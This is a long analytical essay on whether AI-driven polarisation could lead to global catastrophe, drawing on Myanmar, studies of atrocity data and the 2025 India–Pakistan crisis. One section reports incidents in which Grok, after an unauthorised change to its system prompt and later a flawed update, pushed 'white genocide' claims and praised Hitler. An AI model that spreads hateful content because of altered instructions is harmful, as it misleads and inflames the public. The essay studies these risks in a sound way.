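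The investigators' statements about Facebook became more cautious over time. In March 2018 Darusman said social media had played a "determining role" (Time). In its final report in August, the mission called the role "significant" and asked for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence. In its longer account, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), the mission had no doubt that hate speech, including on Facebook, raised tension and made people more receptive to calls for violence. But Facebook had not supplied figures on how hate speech spread in Myanmar, so the mission could not measure the effect.

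Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) goes further, concluding that Facebook's owner, Meta, "substantially contributed" to the abuses because its algorithms promoted content that incited hatred. In one case, Facebook released stickers with peaceful messages that users could put on hateful posts in protest. An activist involved in the campaign told Amnesty that the algorithm treated each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so showed it more widely. Amnesty also cites leaked company research from 2016 which found that Facebook's recommendation systems made extremism worse. However, much of the leaked evidence concerns the platform as a whole and doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed to the abuses in Myanmar.

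Some of the hatred also spread without ranking algorithms. The army secretly ran a network of Facebook pages. The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reports that UN investigators who analysed 43 pages found a "systematic and coordinated" effort to spread fear of the Rohingya. In September 2017, chain messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists that Muslims were preparing to attack on the 11th, while near-identical messages warned Muslims about Buddhists. Local groups linked the messages to at least three violent incidents. People forwarded them privately, so a different ranking algorithm would not have stopped them. More moderators might have helped with public posts, but in mid-2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country.

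The army would probably have committed serious violence against the Rohingya in 2017 even without Facebook or any other social network. It began flying soldiers into northern Rakhine in early August, before the militants struck, and it armed local men. Its units then used much the same methods in village after village, which the mission took as evidence of planning. The army had also burned villages and killed civilians in its wars against other ethnic groups, under a policy that dates from the 1960s, and Rohingya had been expelled before.

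Facebook could still have made the killing easier by increasing public support for it. Victoire Rio, who worked on technology and social issues in Myanmar at the time, wrote that the events of 2017 are hard to tie to individual posts. But she argued that years of online campaigns had helped create the conditions for those events, since the public overwhelmingly supported the army's use of force. Algorithms may have mattered more for violence between civilians than for the army's. In July 2014, a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook and set off deadly riots in Mandalay, and the authorities temporarily blocked the site.

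### Measuring the link between media and attacks

Nobody can rerun Myanmar's history without Facebook. Economists have instead looked for cases in which chance decided how much propaganda people received.

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany over two years. They counted the weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing party, and estimated how many people in each municipality used the page. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in municipalities where more people used the page. That pattern alone does not prove that Facebook caused attacks. For instance, news of a crime by a refugee might both prompt posts and anger people in towns where the AfD was already popular.

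Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at weeks when Facebook or the local internet broke down, since a technical fault has nothing to do with how people feel about refugees. These invented figures show the logic:

| Attacks per 100 towns | Quiet week | Many posts | Many posts, but Facebook is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with heavy use | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Towns with light use | 3 | 5 | 5 |

extra rise with Facebook working = (9 − 4) − (5 − 3) = 3

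extra rise with Facebook down = (6 − 4) − (5 − 3) = 0

The extra rise in attacks in towns with heavy Facebook use largely disappeared during outages. It would have continued if anger at the news explained the whole pattern, so this is good evidence that Facebook helped to turn online hatred into attacks. Because an outage cuts off the whole site, however, the study cannot isolate the effect of ranking. The attacks ranged from vandalism to arson and assault, and they did not grow into mass killing.

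Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues found a related effect in Russia. The social network VK had spread faster in cities that happened to send more students to its founder's university while he was studying there. Greater use of VK led to more ethnic hate crime, but only in cities where nationalist parties had been strong before the network existed.

Older media have had similar effects with no algorithm at all. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the radio station RTLM urged Hutus to kill Tutsis. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive it with villages where hills happened to block the signal. Amnesty cites an early version of his study, in which killings were 65–77% higher in villages with reception. The published version attributes only about a tenth of the violence to the station. The two figures are compatible because few villages had good reception. If 15% of people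 lived in such villages (an invented figure) and killings there were 70% higher, the station's share of the total would be:

(0.15 × 0.70) ÷ (1 + 0.15 × 0.70) = 0.105 ÷ 1.105, or about 10%

The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that the radio mattered even that much. Most of the convicted killers he interviewed said other people had recruited them in person.

Radio in Nazi Germany also worked best on listeners who were already receptive. Maja Adena and her co-authors found that antisemitic broadcasts increased hostility to Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but reduced it in places without one. These results support the second premise for local violence where people already have an enemy. They give less reason to expect that AI could create a new one.

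### Why hostility rarely becomes violence

Reducing people's dislike of their political opponents may not reduce their support for violence, as it should if dislike were the main cause of political violence. Jan Voelkel and his colleagues tested this in experiments with 8,385 Americans, published in 2023. They used three methods known to reduce this dislike, which researchers call affective polarisation: correcting false beliefs about the other party's supporters, reminding people of friends in the other party, and showing them friendly exchanges between rival politicians. All three made people feel warmer towards their opponents, but the team found no convincing evidence that any of them reduced support for partisan violence or for candidates who break democratic rules.

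David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood found a similar result when they had people play a game for money with a partner from the other party, who behaved either generously or selfishly. Players with a generous partner came to like the other party more, but were no more willing to defend democratic norms. In a field experiment on social media feeds, polarisation also fell slightly, but support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

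These experiments were short, and they mostly made people less hostile, whereas the worry about AI is that it will make people more hostile. A small increase in hostility might not affect someone who has learned to hate in the same way that a small decrease affects a moderate. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik have also shown why polarisation could damage institutions without making anyone violent. They asked Americans to choose between invented candidates, and found that few voters would abandon their own party's candidate for behaving undemocratically. A politician may therefore be able to ignore a court ruling if supporters dislike the opponent more than they dislike the violation.

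Fear of opponents may be more dangerous than dislike of them. In 2022 Joseph Mernyk and his colleagues reported that American partisans overestimated the other side's support for violence by 245% or more. Telling people the true figure cut their own support for violence by about a third. The chain messages in Myanmar exploited the same fear by telling each community that the other was about to attack. A ranking algorithm could increase this fear by giving the angriest users the most attention, and a swarm could do so by posing as violent opponents. Researchers studying AI and violence would therefore do better to measure what people expect from the other side than to rely on a feeling thermometer.

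Surveys also exaggerate how many people accept violence, as Westwood and his colleagues showed, because some respondents are inattentive and some questions are vague. Earlier estimates of the share of Americans who supported partisan violence had a median of 18.5%, compared with 2.9% for the team's own estimates. Even 2.9% would be more than seven million adults, nearly all of whom never attack anyone. Worldwide, too, far more people condone violence than commit it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites Gallup data suggesting that around 760 million adults thought it sometimes justified for individuals or small groups to kill civilians.

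Research on civil war helps explain this gap. James Fearon and David Laitin compared countries that had civil wars between 1945 and 1999 with countries that did not. At similar income levels, ethnically or religiously diverse countries were no more prone to civil war than others. Poverty, political instability and mountainous terrain were better predictors. A country with $1,000 less income per person had 41% higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. Fearon and Laitin argue that every country contains some people angry enough to fight, but a poor state often lacks the police, roads and competent army to stop a small band of rebels from growing.

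Other researchers think this account gives too little weight to grievance. Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min recorded which ethnic groups had a share of political power, and found that excluded groups were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost power. Their finding concerns exclusion by the state, which is different from dislike between neighbours. Many of the Rohingya and Rakhine people who spoke to the UN mission said the two communities had got on well before 2012, despite decades of official discrimination.

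Leaders often decide whether hostility turns into killing. Steven Wilkinson studied riots between Hindus and Muslims in India and found that state governments usually stopped the riots when they needed Muslim votes. Two states could have similar mobs and religious divisions but differ in whether the police had orders to intervene. Revolutions also need more than an angry public. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that they often require the state's administration and army to break down first, for example under the strain of a losing war.

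AI-driven hostility would probably also have to change what soldiers, police officers and politicians do before it could cause mass violence in a stable country. They use the same feeds and chatbots as everyone else, but we can learn little about them from experiments on ordinary volunteers.

### The deadliest events since 1800

The historical case for treating extremism as a global catastrophic risk rests on a few enormous atrocities. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and co-authors, lists 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and 266 million in total. The ten deadliest account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68%. Althaus and his co-authors judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of those ten, including Stalin's and Mao's regimes. They attribute the other two, the First World War and King Leopold II's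 rule in the Congo, mainly to great-power rivalry and greed, respectively.

They then classified the events with more than 500,000 deaths, which together killed 253 million people. Fanatical actors account for 69% of these deaths and non-fanatical ones for 16%, which leaves 15% in neither group. By type of government, totalitarian regimes account for 60% of the deaths, other authoritarian regimes for 30% and democracies for less than 3%.

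An average gives a poor idea of such data. The mean death toll of the 116 events is 2.3 million, but the ten worst killed 18 million each on average and the other 106 killed 0.8 million each. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme cases are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Human height is the opposite case, since nobody is ten times taller than average. A simple formula for a heavy tail is:

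share of events that kill more than x people = (100,000 ÷ x)^α

The exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly larger events become rarer. With α = 1, an event ten times as deadly is ten times as rare. Among 1,000 imaginary events, the formula then predicts:

| Deaths per event | Number of events | Average deaths per event | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 1 million | 900 | 0.26 million | 230 million |
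| 1 million to 10 million | 90 | 2.6 million | 230 million |
| 10 million to 100 million | 9 | 26 million | 230 million |

The nine events in the last row kill as many people as the 900 in the first. The formula also predicts one event that kills more than 100 million. A historian who studied 20 of these events at random would have about an 82% chance of finding none that killed more than 10 million people, and would probably conclude that such events do not happen. For the same reason, a few quiet decades are weak evidence that the danger has passed. Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace between states since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it clearly differed from the earlier pattern of wars.

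Most political violence kills far too few people to reach the threshold for a global catastrophe. The death toll of the 2017 attacks on the Rohingya was about a tenth that of the smallest event on the list, and a thousandth of the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic treated as clearly catastrophic. An increase in riots and hate crimes would be a poor measure of catastrophic risk. The risk depends on whether division makes a conflict more likely to become one of the very largest, and no experiment comes close to measuring that.

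### Disputes over the atrocity data

Critics have questioned which deaths the list includes. It covers only intentional killing, so it leaves out the famines in British India (25–30 million deaths) and during Mao's Great Leap Forward (around 30 million). But it includes the Soviet famine in Ukraine in the 1930s, on the grounds that Stalin deliberately made it worse. One reader objected that choosing intentional killings and then finding fanatics behind them is circular. Althaus and his co-authors replied that people also kill deliberately for land, money or strategic advantage, as in the Congo, so the result could have been different.

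They also said that including the famines would not change the picture much, and a rough calculation supports them. Adding 27 million deaths from the Indian famines and 30 million from the Great Leap Forward raises the total for the larger events from 253 million to 310 million. If the Great Leap Forward counts as fanatical and the Indian famines do not, fanatical actors' share falls from 69% to 66%. If neither counts, it falls to 56%.

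Classification is a harder problem, because the list splits the Second World War into three entries, which gives fanaticism more places in the top ten. Althaus et al. respond that the war, Mao's China, Stalin's Soviet Union and the Taiping Rebellion together almost certainly killed more than 100 million people, however they are grouped. Adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars to the list and cut the fanatical entries from eight to seven. The death tolls are also uncertain. In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) puts deaths in mass killings since 1900 at between 80 million and 200 million.

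A scholar from Indonesia raised a deeper worry about the label, pointing to the anti-communist purge of 1965–66. The Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and one million people, with encouragement from Western governments that claimed to defend freedom. Althaus's side replied that fanatical anti-communism drove the killings, and that Western governments betrayed liberal principles by supporting them. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because liberalism can never be at fault if a liberal government's support for a massacre always counts as a lapse into fanaticism. The dispute hardly affects the totals, since one million deaths is less than half a percent of 253 million.

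Other readers doubted that ideology causes the killing at all. One compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. This reader pointed out that the Mongols tolerated many religions while they conquered much of Asia, and thought imbalances of power explained atrocities better. The reply was that the United States had enormous military superiority from about 1990 to 2015, a period with relatively few wars between states, so it matters what powerful people want. Althaus and his co-authors accept that instability, rivalry and grievance contributed to every case, but maintain that the Holocaust, Stalin's Great Purge and Mao's Cultural Revolution would plausibly not have happened without fanaticism.

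The two explanations can work together. *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) models atrocities as attempts to gain territory, and group identity makes such attempts more likely. In data for 1800–2020, religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all linked to mass atrocities, with religion a stronger factor than ethnicity. But these statistical links do not show how many deaths less fanaticism would have prevented. The 174 million deaths that Althaus et al. attribute to fanatical actors include soldiers and civilians who might also have died in a less fanatical war.

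The list also cannot show how dangerous a typical fanatical movement is, because it includes only major atrocities. Most extreme sects and parties never kill 100,000 people, so they do not appear on it. Even if fanatics were behind every major atrocity, the chance that any particular movement would commit one could still be tiny.

Most of the movements that have killed on this scale first took control of a state. After his armed coup failed in 1923, Hitler reluctantly decided that the Nazis would have to enter parliament. They won 37% of the vote in July 1932, and conservative politicians made him chancellor six months later, believing they could control him. An AI system that moved a few percent of voters in a close election could help such a party far more than one that inspired the same number of people to riot. The party would still need a crisis that made voters desperate, rivals who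 underestimated it, and courts and an army that went along with what it did once in power.

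## How a local breakdown could become global

A regime can kill a large share of its own people and still do little harm beyond its borders. The direct argument therefore needs two more premises: that a breakdown spreads or strikes many countries together, and that the total harm reaches the threshold for a global catastrophe. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, offer a way to test both. They divide a catastrophe into three parts:

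- A critical system fails, meaning something that humanity needs in order to go on living as it does now, such as the food supply.
- The failure spreads around the world.
- People fail to prevent the damage or to limit it.

A large asteroid impact would send dust around the world, blocking sunlight and causing harvests to fail everywhere. It would happen because people lacked the technology to deflect the asteroid. A crop failure in one region falls far short of a global catastrophe because nothing spreads it to other regions, and the same is true of most civil wars.

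Avin and colleagues classify eight scenarios, including pandemics, nuclear war and ecosystem collapse, but not social breakdown. They do, however, describe ideologies and viral videos as "cultural replicators", ideas that encourage people to pass them on. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) models six pathways, none specific to social division. The closest is geopolitical risk, in which a race to develop AI raises tension until a minor event starts a war.

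The table applies the three parts to five routes by which division could do global harm.

| Route | What fails | How the harm spreads | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI systems | Public order in many countries | The same software runs everywhere | Checks inside the company |
| Imitation | Public order in one country after another | People copy a movement from abroad | Local police, parties and courts |
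| A central state breaks down or falls to fanatics | Control of weapons, trade or finance | Markets, alliances or conquest | That state's own institutions |
| War between major powers | Cities, then the food supply | Alliances, and smoke that blocks sunlight | Diplomacy and fear of retaliation |
| A small group seeks mass death | People's health | An infectious disease, for example | Police and controls on dangerous materials |

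Shared systems and imitation can cause global harm only if there is unrest in many countries. The other routes require division to change the behaviour of only one government, a pair of rivals or a small group, because weapons or markets then spread the harm abroad.

### One company's software in many countries

The largest chatbots now have enough users to cause trouble in many countries at once. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide, up from just over 900 million in February (ПРАЙМ, *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*, 2026). Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). The AI summaries above Google's search results reach over 2.5 billion people a month (Exame, *Gemini encosta no ChatGPT com 950 milhões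 de usuários*, 2026).

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has already gone wrong for many users at once. It answers questions in public on X, so bystanders read its replies too. For *Asking Grok* (2026), researchers collected a sample of 452,045 of these replies from less than twelve weeks in spring 2025.

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions for how a chatbot should behave (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). The company admitted that someone had got around its review process (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). It had given a similar explanation for an incident in February (The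 Decoder, 2025).

In July 2025, an update caused Grok to praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the update had restored some old instructions. These told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. As a result, Grok repeated and reinforced whatever hatred was already in a thread. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to praise Hitler in less than a day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but Grok's failures began with changes inside xAI.

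These episodes are good evidence that a few lines of text can change what a chatbot tells people in every country where it is used, and that an employee can make such a change without permission or a company can make it by accident. The episodes do not show that anyone's beliefs changed. The changes were so crude and public that xAI had to act quickly. A slight bias in private conversations would be much harder to notice, and an owner who had chosen it would not want to correct it.

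The weakest step on this route is the assumption that the same output would cause a breakdown in each country. If one ChatGPT user in 100,000 came to accept political violence (an invented rate), that would be 12,000 people, scattered over most of the world's countries and angry at different enemies. A chatbot that flattered everyone would not unite them, since it would agree with both a Hindu nationalist in Delhi and an Islamist in Lahore.

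A common cause can still matter a great deal when the risk to each country is modest. Suppose ten countries each have a 10% chance of breakdown over a decade. In one version the risks are independent. In the other, there is a 10% chance of a shared shock that raises every country's risk to 55%, and without the shock each country's risk is 5%:

average risk per country = (0.10 × 55%) + (0.90 × 5%) = 10%

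| Outcome over the decade (invented figures) | Independent risks | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of breakdowns | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no breakdown | 35% | 54% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.16% | 7.4% |
| Chance of all ten | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 4,000 |

The average is the same, but the common cause makes five or more breakdowns about 45 times as likely. It also makes a decade with no breakdowns more likely, so a long calm would not show that the countries were safe from a shared shock. The example does not show that chatbots are such a cause. A recession or a rise in food prices could have the same effect, and governments have far more experience of how those lead to unrest.

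Competition between companies reduces the danger, because a fault in Grok does not affect ChatGPT. However, separate systems can fail together if they react to each other. Chin describes the "flash crash" of May 2010, when one large sell order set off automated trading programs at many firms. US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered within half an hour. Prices can recover that fast because traders buy shares that look cheap, but there is no equally reliable way to correct a false belief.

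Checks inside an AI company are the obvious restraint, but at xAI they failed repeatedly. Avin and colleagues found a similar weakness behind the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. The authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. An AI company that reviews its own changes has the same conflict of interest.

### Movements that cross borders

Political movements spread by imitation long before AI. In 1848 a revolution in Paris set off uprisings across much of Europe within weeks. The political scientist Kurt Weyland argues that people abroad drew hasty conclusions from the French success and rose up where conditions were much less favourable, which helps explain why most of the uprisings failed. After the Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917, communists set up governments in Hungary and Bavaria, but both fell within months.

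Communism eventually reached a global scale. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that at its peak it ruled states with more than a third of humanity. It spread partly through imitation, but also because the Soviet army put communists in power across much of eastern Europe. Once communism had taken over a great power, it could use that state's army and money to spread further.

The Arab uprisings of 2010–11 are the best recent test of how far unrest can spread by imitation with the help of social media. The fall of Tunisia's president encouraged protesters in Egypt, Libya, Syria, Yemen and Bahrain. The uprisings were mostly popular movements against dictators rather than extremist movements, and their outcomes depended heavily on what each country's army did. The wars that followed in Syria and Yemen together killed around a million people, counting deaths from hunger and disease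 in Yemen. That is about a tenth of the ten-million-death threshold.

Extremists copy each other across borders too. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 streamed the attack online, and a gunman who killed ten Black people in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 named him as an inspiration. Tens of thousands of volunteers from over eighty countries travelled to join the Islamic State (ISIS) in Syria, according to Althaus et al. In January 2023, supporters of Brazil's defeated president Jair Bolsonaro stormed the country's congress, supreme court and presidential palace after months of unfounded claims about a stolen election, much as Donald Trump's supporters had stormed the US Capitol two years earlier.

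AI could speed up this copying. It can translate a manifesto at almost no cost, and an AI swarm could make a foreign movement look as if it already had many local supporters. But the movement still needs a local grievance, and usually some soldiers or politicians who take its side. The spread is most likely to fail because these are missing, and cheap translation doesn't provide them.

Extreme nationalists have a further problem, because the movement they copy often regards them as inferior. Fanatics of different kinds also tend to see each other as mortal enemies. Althaus and his co-authors count this among the main reasons fanaticism may lose in the long run, though they note that Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years.

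### When a central state breaks down or changes hands

Trouble in a state with nuclear weapons or a very large economy can affect everyone, while trouble in a small country may go unnoticed abroad. The financial crisis of 2008 began with bad mortgages in the United States, and the world economy shrank the following year. Political paralysis in Washington could plausibly do similar damage if, for example, Congress refused to pay the government's debts.

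The collapse of the Soviet Union is the closest thing to a test of breakdown in a nuclear state. In August 1991 communist hardliners attempted a coup, which failed in three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the parliament building in Moscow. By the end of the year the country had split into fifteen states, four of which had nuclear weapons on their soil. No weapon went off, and by the end of 1996 all the warheads outside Russia had been moved there. The collapse still did severe harm inside Russia. Tamara Men and her colleagues estimated in 2003 that 2.5 to 3 million more Russian adults had died in middle age between 1992 and 2001 than would have died at 1991 death rates.

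The Soviet collapse shows that a nuclear state can break down without nuclear war, even when its huge arsenal has several possible owners. But one lucky escape doesn't prove that the next breakdown would be safe. The outcome might have been different if the Soviet republics had hated each other as much as Serbs and Croats did at the time.

A fanatical takeover of a working state is probably more dangerous than a state's collapse, because the new regime can give orders to the army. Hitler's government started a world war less than seven years after taking office. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* finds only three authoritarian states that are clearly governed by fanatical ideologies today: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. A fanatical government in Washington, Beijing or Moscow would have much greater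 resources, but the evidence about AI supports this step least. Existing experiments measure changes of a few points in opinions or feelings, whereas most fanatics have come to power through coups or revolutions, as the same paper notes.

They also argue that a democracy is much harder to turn into a totalitarian state than an existing dictatorship is, because would-be rulers must first dismantle elections, courts and people's expectations of liberty. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the parliament and the election commission. Members of parliament climbed over fences to get in and voted the decree down within about three hours. The constitutional court removed Yoon from office four months later. Conspiracy theories about rigged elections, which had circulated on the Korean right for years, had apparently helped to persuade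 the head of a major economy to attempt this, but he did not have enough help to succeed.

### Could a fanatical regime last forever?

A captured state would be an existential catastrophe if its rule became worldwide and permanent. No dictatorship has achieved either so far, but Althaus and his co-authors argue that advanced AI could remove some of the obstacles. They suspect that the worst futures would come from AI that faithfully carries out the wishes of someone like Stalin, and they are less worried about AI that disobeys people.

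Their argument starts from how such regimes have ended. Peaceful protest has brought down many governments, but not the most totalitarian ones. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, while foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge regime in Cambodia. Advanced AI could weaken each of these remedies:

- Revolt or refusal: AI could watch everybody and do work that now requires soldiers, police officers and officials. A ruler would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order, as the soldiers in Moscow did.
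- Death: technology that greatly extended life, or that could copy a mind into a computer, might let one person rule indefinitely.
- Invasion: other countries might not dare to attack. North Korea has an economy of only about $30 billion a year, but its weapons make an attack extremely costly.

The ruler's death is arguably the most important source of change in a dictatorship. Mass terror in the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died in 1953, and China abandoned many of Mao's policies within a few years of his death. Both Communist parties stayed in power, but their new leaders had different aims. A ruler who never died, or an AI system that enforced his wishes after his death, would remove this source of change.

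Fanatical regimes also have weaknesses that obedient AI might not fix. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best physicists and rejected relativity as "Jewish physics", which contributed to the failure of its nuclear programme. A regime that insists its AI confirm the official creed may lose to rivals whose AI is designed to find the truth. But dictators have often made exceptions for subjects that mattered to their power, and they can steal technology they can't develop themselves. The Soviet Union, for example, built nuclear weapons under Stalin.

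Althaus and his co-authors think that fanaticism is more likely to die out than to conquer the world. The scenario they take most seriously is one in which several powers survive and fanatics permanently control some of them. They cite a forecast from Metaculus, a site where volunteers predict future events, that gave a 74% chance that several powers, rather than one, would dominate a world with transformative AI. A permanent tyranny over one country would be terrible for its inhabitants, but it would not be an existential catastrophe unless the regime could also dictate what everyone else did.

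This argument depends on AI that can replace armies and civil services. Feeds, chatbots and swarms matter here only because they might help decide who is in power when that technology arrives. The argument is largely theoretical, and a handful of past dictatorships is a small sample for predicting whether a future one would be permanent. Still, a permanent dictatorship would be so bad that even a small chance of one is worth reducing.

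### False reports and the India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025

War between major powers could kill enough people to meet any threshold for a global catastrophe, and it takes only two governments making terrible decisions to start one. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists five common causes of war, four of which fanaticism seems to make worse. Fanatics overestimate their chances of winning, refuse to bargain over what they hold sacred, and usually rule without voters who could punish them for a disastrous war. Rivals also have little reason to trust a peace deal with them, because their threats are easier to believe than their promises. The fifth cause is bluffing about military strength, which all kinds of government do.

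Falsehoods spread during a recent war between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, 2025). India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Indian forces struck Pakistan on 7 May, and four days of fighting followed. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* calls it the most serious military crisis between the two countries in decades. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) counts it as their sixth crisis since they tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

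False reports reached large audiences. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) found false claims on X with millions of views and no sign of moderation. RNZ (2025) reported that several news outlets used film of a 2023 naval exercise as proof that India had attacked the port of Karachi. Thousands of Indian accounts shared a convincing deepfake meant to damage Pakistani morale, and it reached television debates before anyone exposed it.

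AI played a smaller part in this than some headlines suggested. DevX's *AI fuels misinformation during India-Pakistan conflict* reports that 64.4% of fact-checks about the fighting dealt with old and unrelated material, such as footage from Gaza or Sudan with a new caption. The Pakistani group Digital Rights Foundation nevertheless thinks that AI's role in spreading hatred and false stories is growing (*Disinformation Platform Power and the India Pakistan Crisis of 2025*, 2026), which seems likely as the tools become cheaper and better.

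It is harder to tell whether the false reports made the fighting worse. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025) argues that online disinformation fed the escalation by shaping public opinion and diplomacy. There was also plenty of anger offline. Arab News' *No truce in India-Pakistan disinformation war* reports that researchers recorded 64 hate speech events in India between 22 April and 2 May, and that people filmed and shared most of them. But the attack at Pahalgam would have caused anger even without false reports, and nobody has publicly shown that either government ordered a strike because of one.

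Outsiders were most alarmed by a real attack, India's strike on the Nur Khan air base, close to the headquarters of Pakistan's armed forces. American officials reportedly worried that Pakistan would see the strike as a threat to its control of its nuclear weapons, and they stepped up efforts to calm the crisis (Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis*). At that moment, a false report that Pakistan's nuclear command had lost contact with its forces could have been far more dangerous than fake victory videos, and leaders might have had only minutes to check it.

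False claims of victory may even have made it easier for India and Pakistan to stop fighting in May 2025. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes past restraint partly to each side's confidence that the other will not force it into a humiliating defeat. Both governments declared victory, and citizens who believed their own side's claims had less reason to demand more fighting. The harm may come later, if both publics remember a triumph and expect the next war to go equally well. Pervaiz's *One Year After Pahalgam* (2026) treats such rival accounts as a factor in what happens next between two countries with nearly 1.7 billion people at risk.

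An invented chain of probabilities shows which steps matter most. Each figure in the table assumes that everything above it has already happened.

| Step in a single crisis | Invented chance |
|---|---|
| False reports reach most of the public in both countries | 90% |
| Public anger leads a government to order a strike it would have avoided | 10% |
| The other side answers with a heavier strike | 50% |
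| Outside mediation fails | 40% |
| One side uses a nuclear weapon | 2% |

chance of the whole chain = 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.00036, or about 1 in 2,800

Even if better fakes raised the chance of widespread false reports to 100%, the total risk would rise only from 1 in 2,800 to 1 in 2,500. If the chance of nuclear use rose from 2% to 10%, the total risk would be about 1 in 560. The total can never exceed the smallest probability in the chain, so anyone estimating the danger from AI should study its effect on leaders and military commanders before counting fake videos. Over twenty such crises, a risk of 1 in 2,800 each time adds up to about 1 in 140.

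The steps may also share a cause. A public that hates the enemy enough to demand a strike may also punish a leader who accepts mediation. If so, 40% is too low an estimate of the chance that mediation fails.

Trustworthy information can reduce the demand for fakes. After India's air strikes on Pakistan in 2019, satellite pictures showed no visible damage to the main target. After strikes in 2025, Indian officials quickly presented images of what they had hit. Jency Jacob, head of the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, said in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* that the images satisfied Indian audiences for a while, so they felt less need to invent evidence. India's government also ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts, including some belonging to news outlets. Such orders may remove reliable reports along with false ones.

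### Small groups that seek mass death

A small group does not need to win over a country if it can obtain a sufficiently destructive weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the best-known group to have tried. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war that only his followers would survive. In March 1995, members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, injuring thousands of people and killing 14, including a woman who died of her injuries in 2020.

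Aum had advantages that few violent groups share. It had tens of thousands of followers in Japan and Russia, a great deal of money and trained scientists, and for years the Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation. Its attempts to make biological weapons still appear to have harmed nobody. The subway attack's death toll would have to be about 700,000 times higher to reach 10 million.

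Finding people willing to kill was therefore not Aum's main difficulty. Asahara persuaded educated people to commit mass murder without a ranking algorithm or a chatbot. Aum lacked technical ability, so it might have gained more from AI that helped its scientists than from AI that radicalised more people. A large following would also have been of little use to the sender of the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Chin notes that investigators concluded the sender had expert knowledge and access to sophisticated laboratory equipment.

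Of the weapons that a small group might plausibly seek, only something that copies itself, such as a contagious disease, could spread around the world without further help. Nerve gas, by contrast, harms the people near it and then disperses. Chin described how much language models help with biological weapons as a matter of debate in 2025, but he saw a clearer risk when people combine these models with AI tools for biological design. Language models have improved considerably since then.

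Radicalisation and AI help with weapons would be most dangerous in combination. Suppose (these figures are invented too) that 1,000 people in the world have the skills to cause a pandemic, and that one in 10,000 people with such skills would want to. The expected number of people with both the skills and the will is 0.1. If AI doubled the share who were willing, that number would rise to 0.2. If AI instead gave a million people the skills, the number would be 100, and doubling the willing share as well would raise it to 200. Protecting dangerous knowledge and materials therefore reduces the risk more than preventing radicalisation does, unless the skills have already spread. The police are also more likely to catch a large group than a small one, because each extra member might inform on it.

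### What slows the spread

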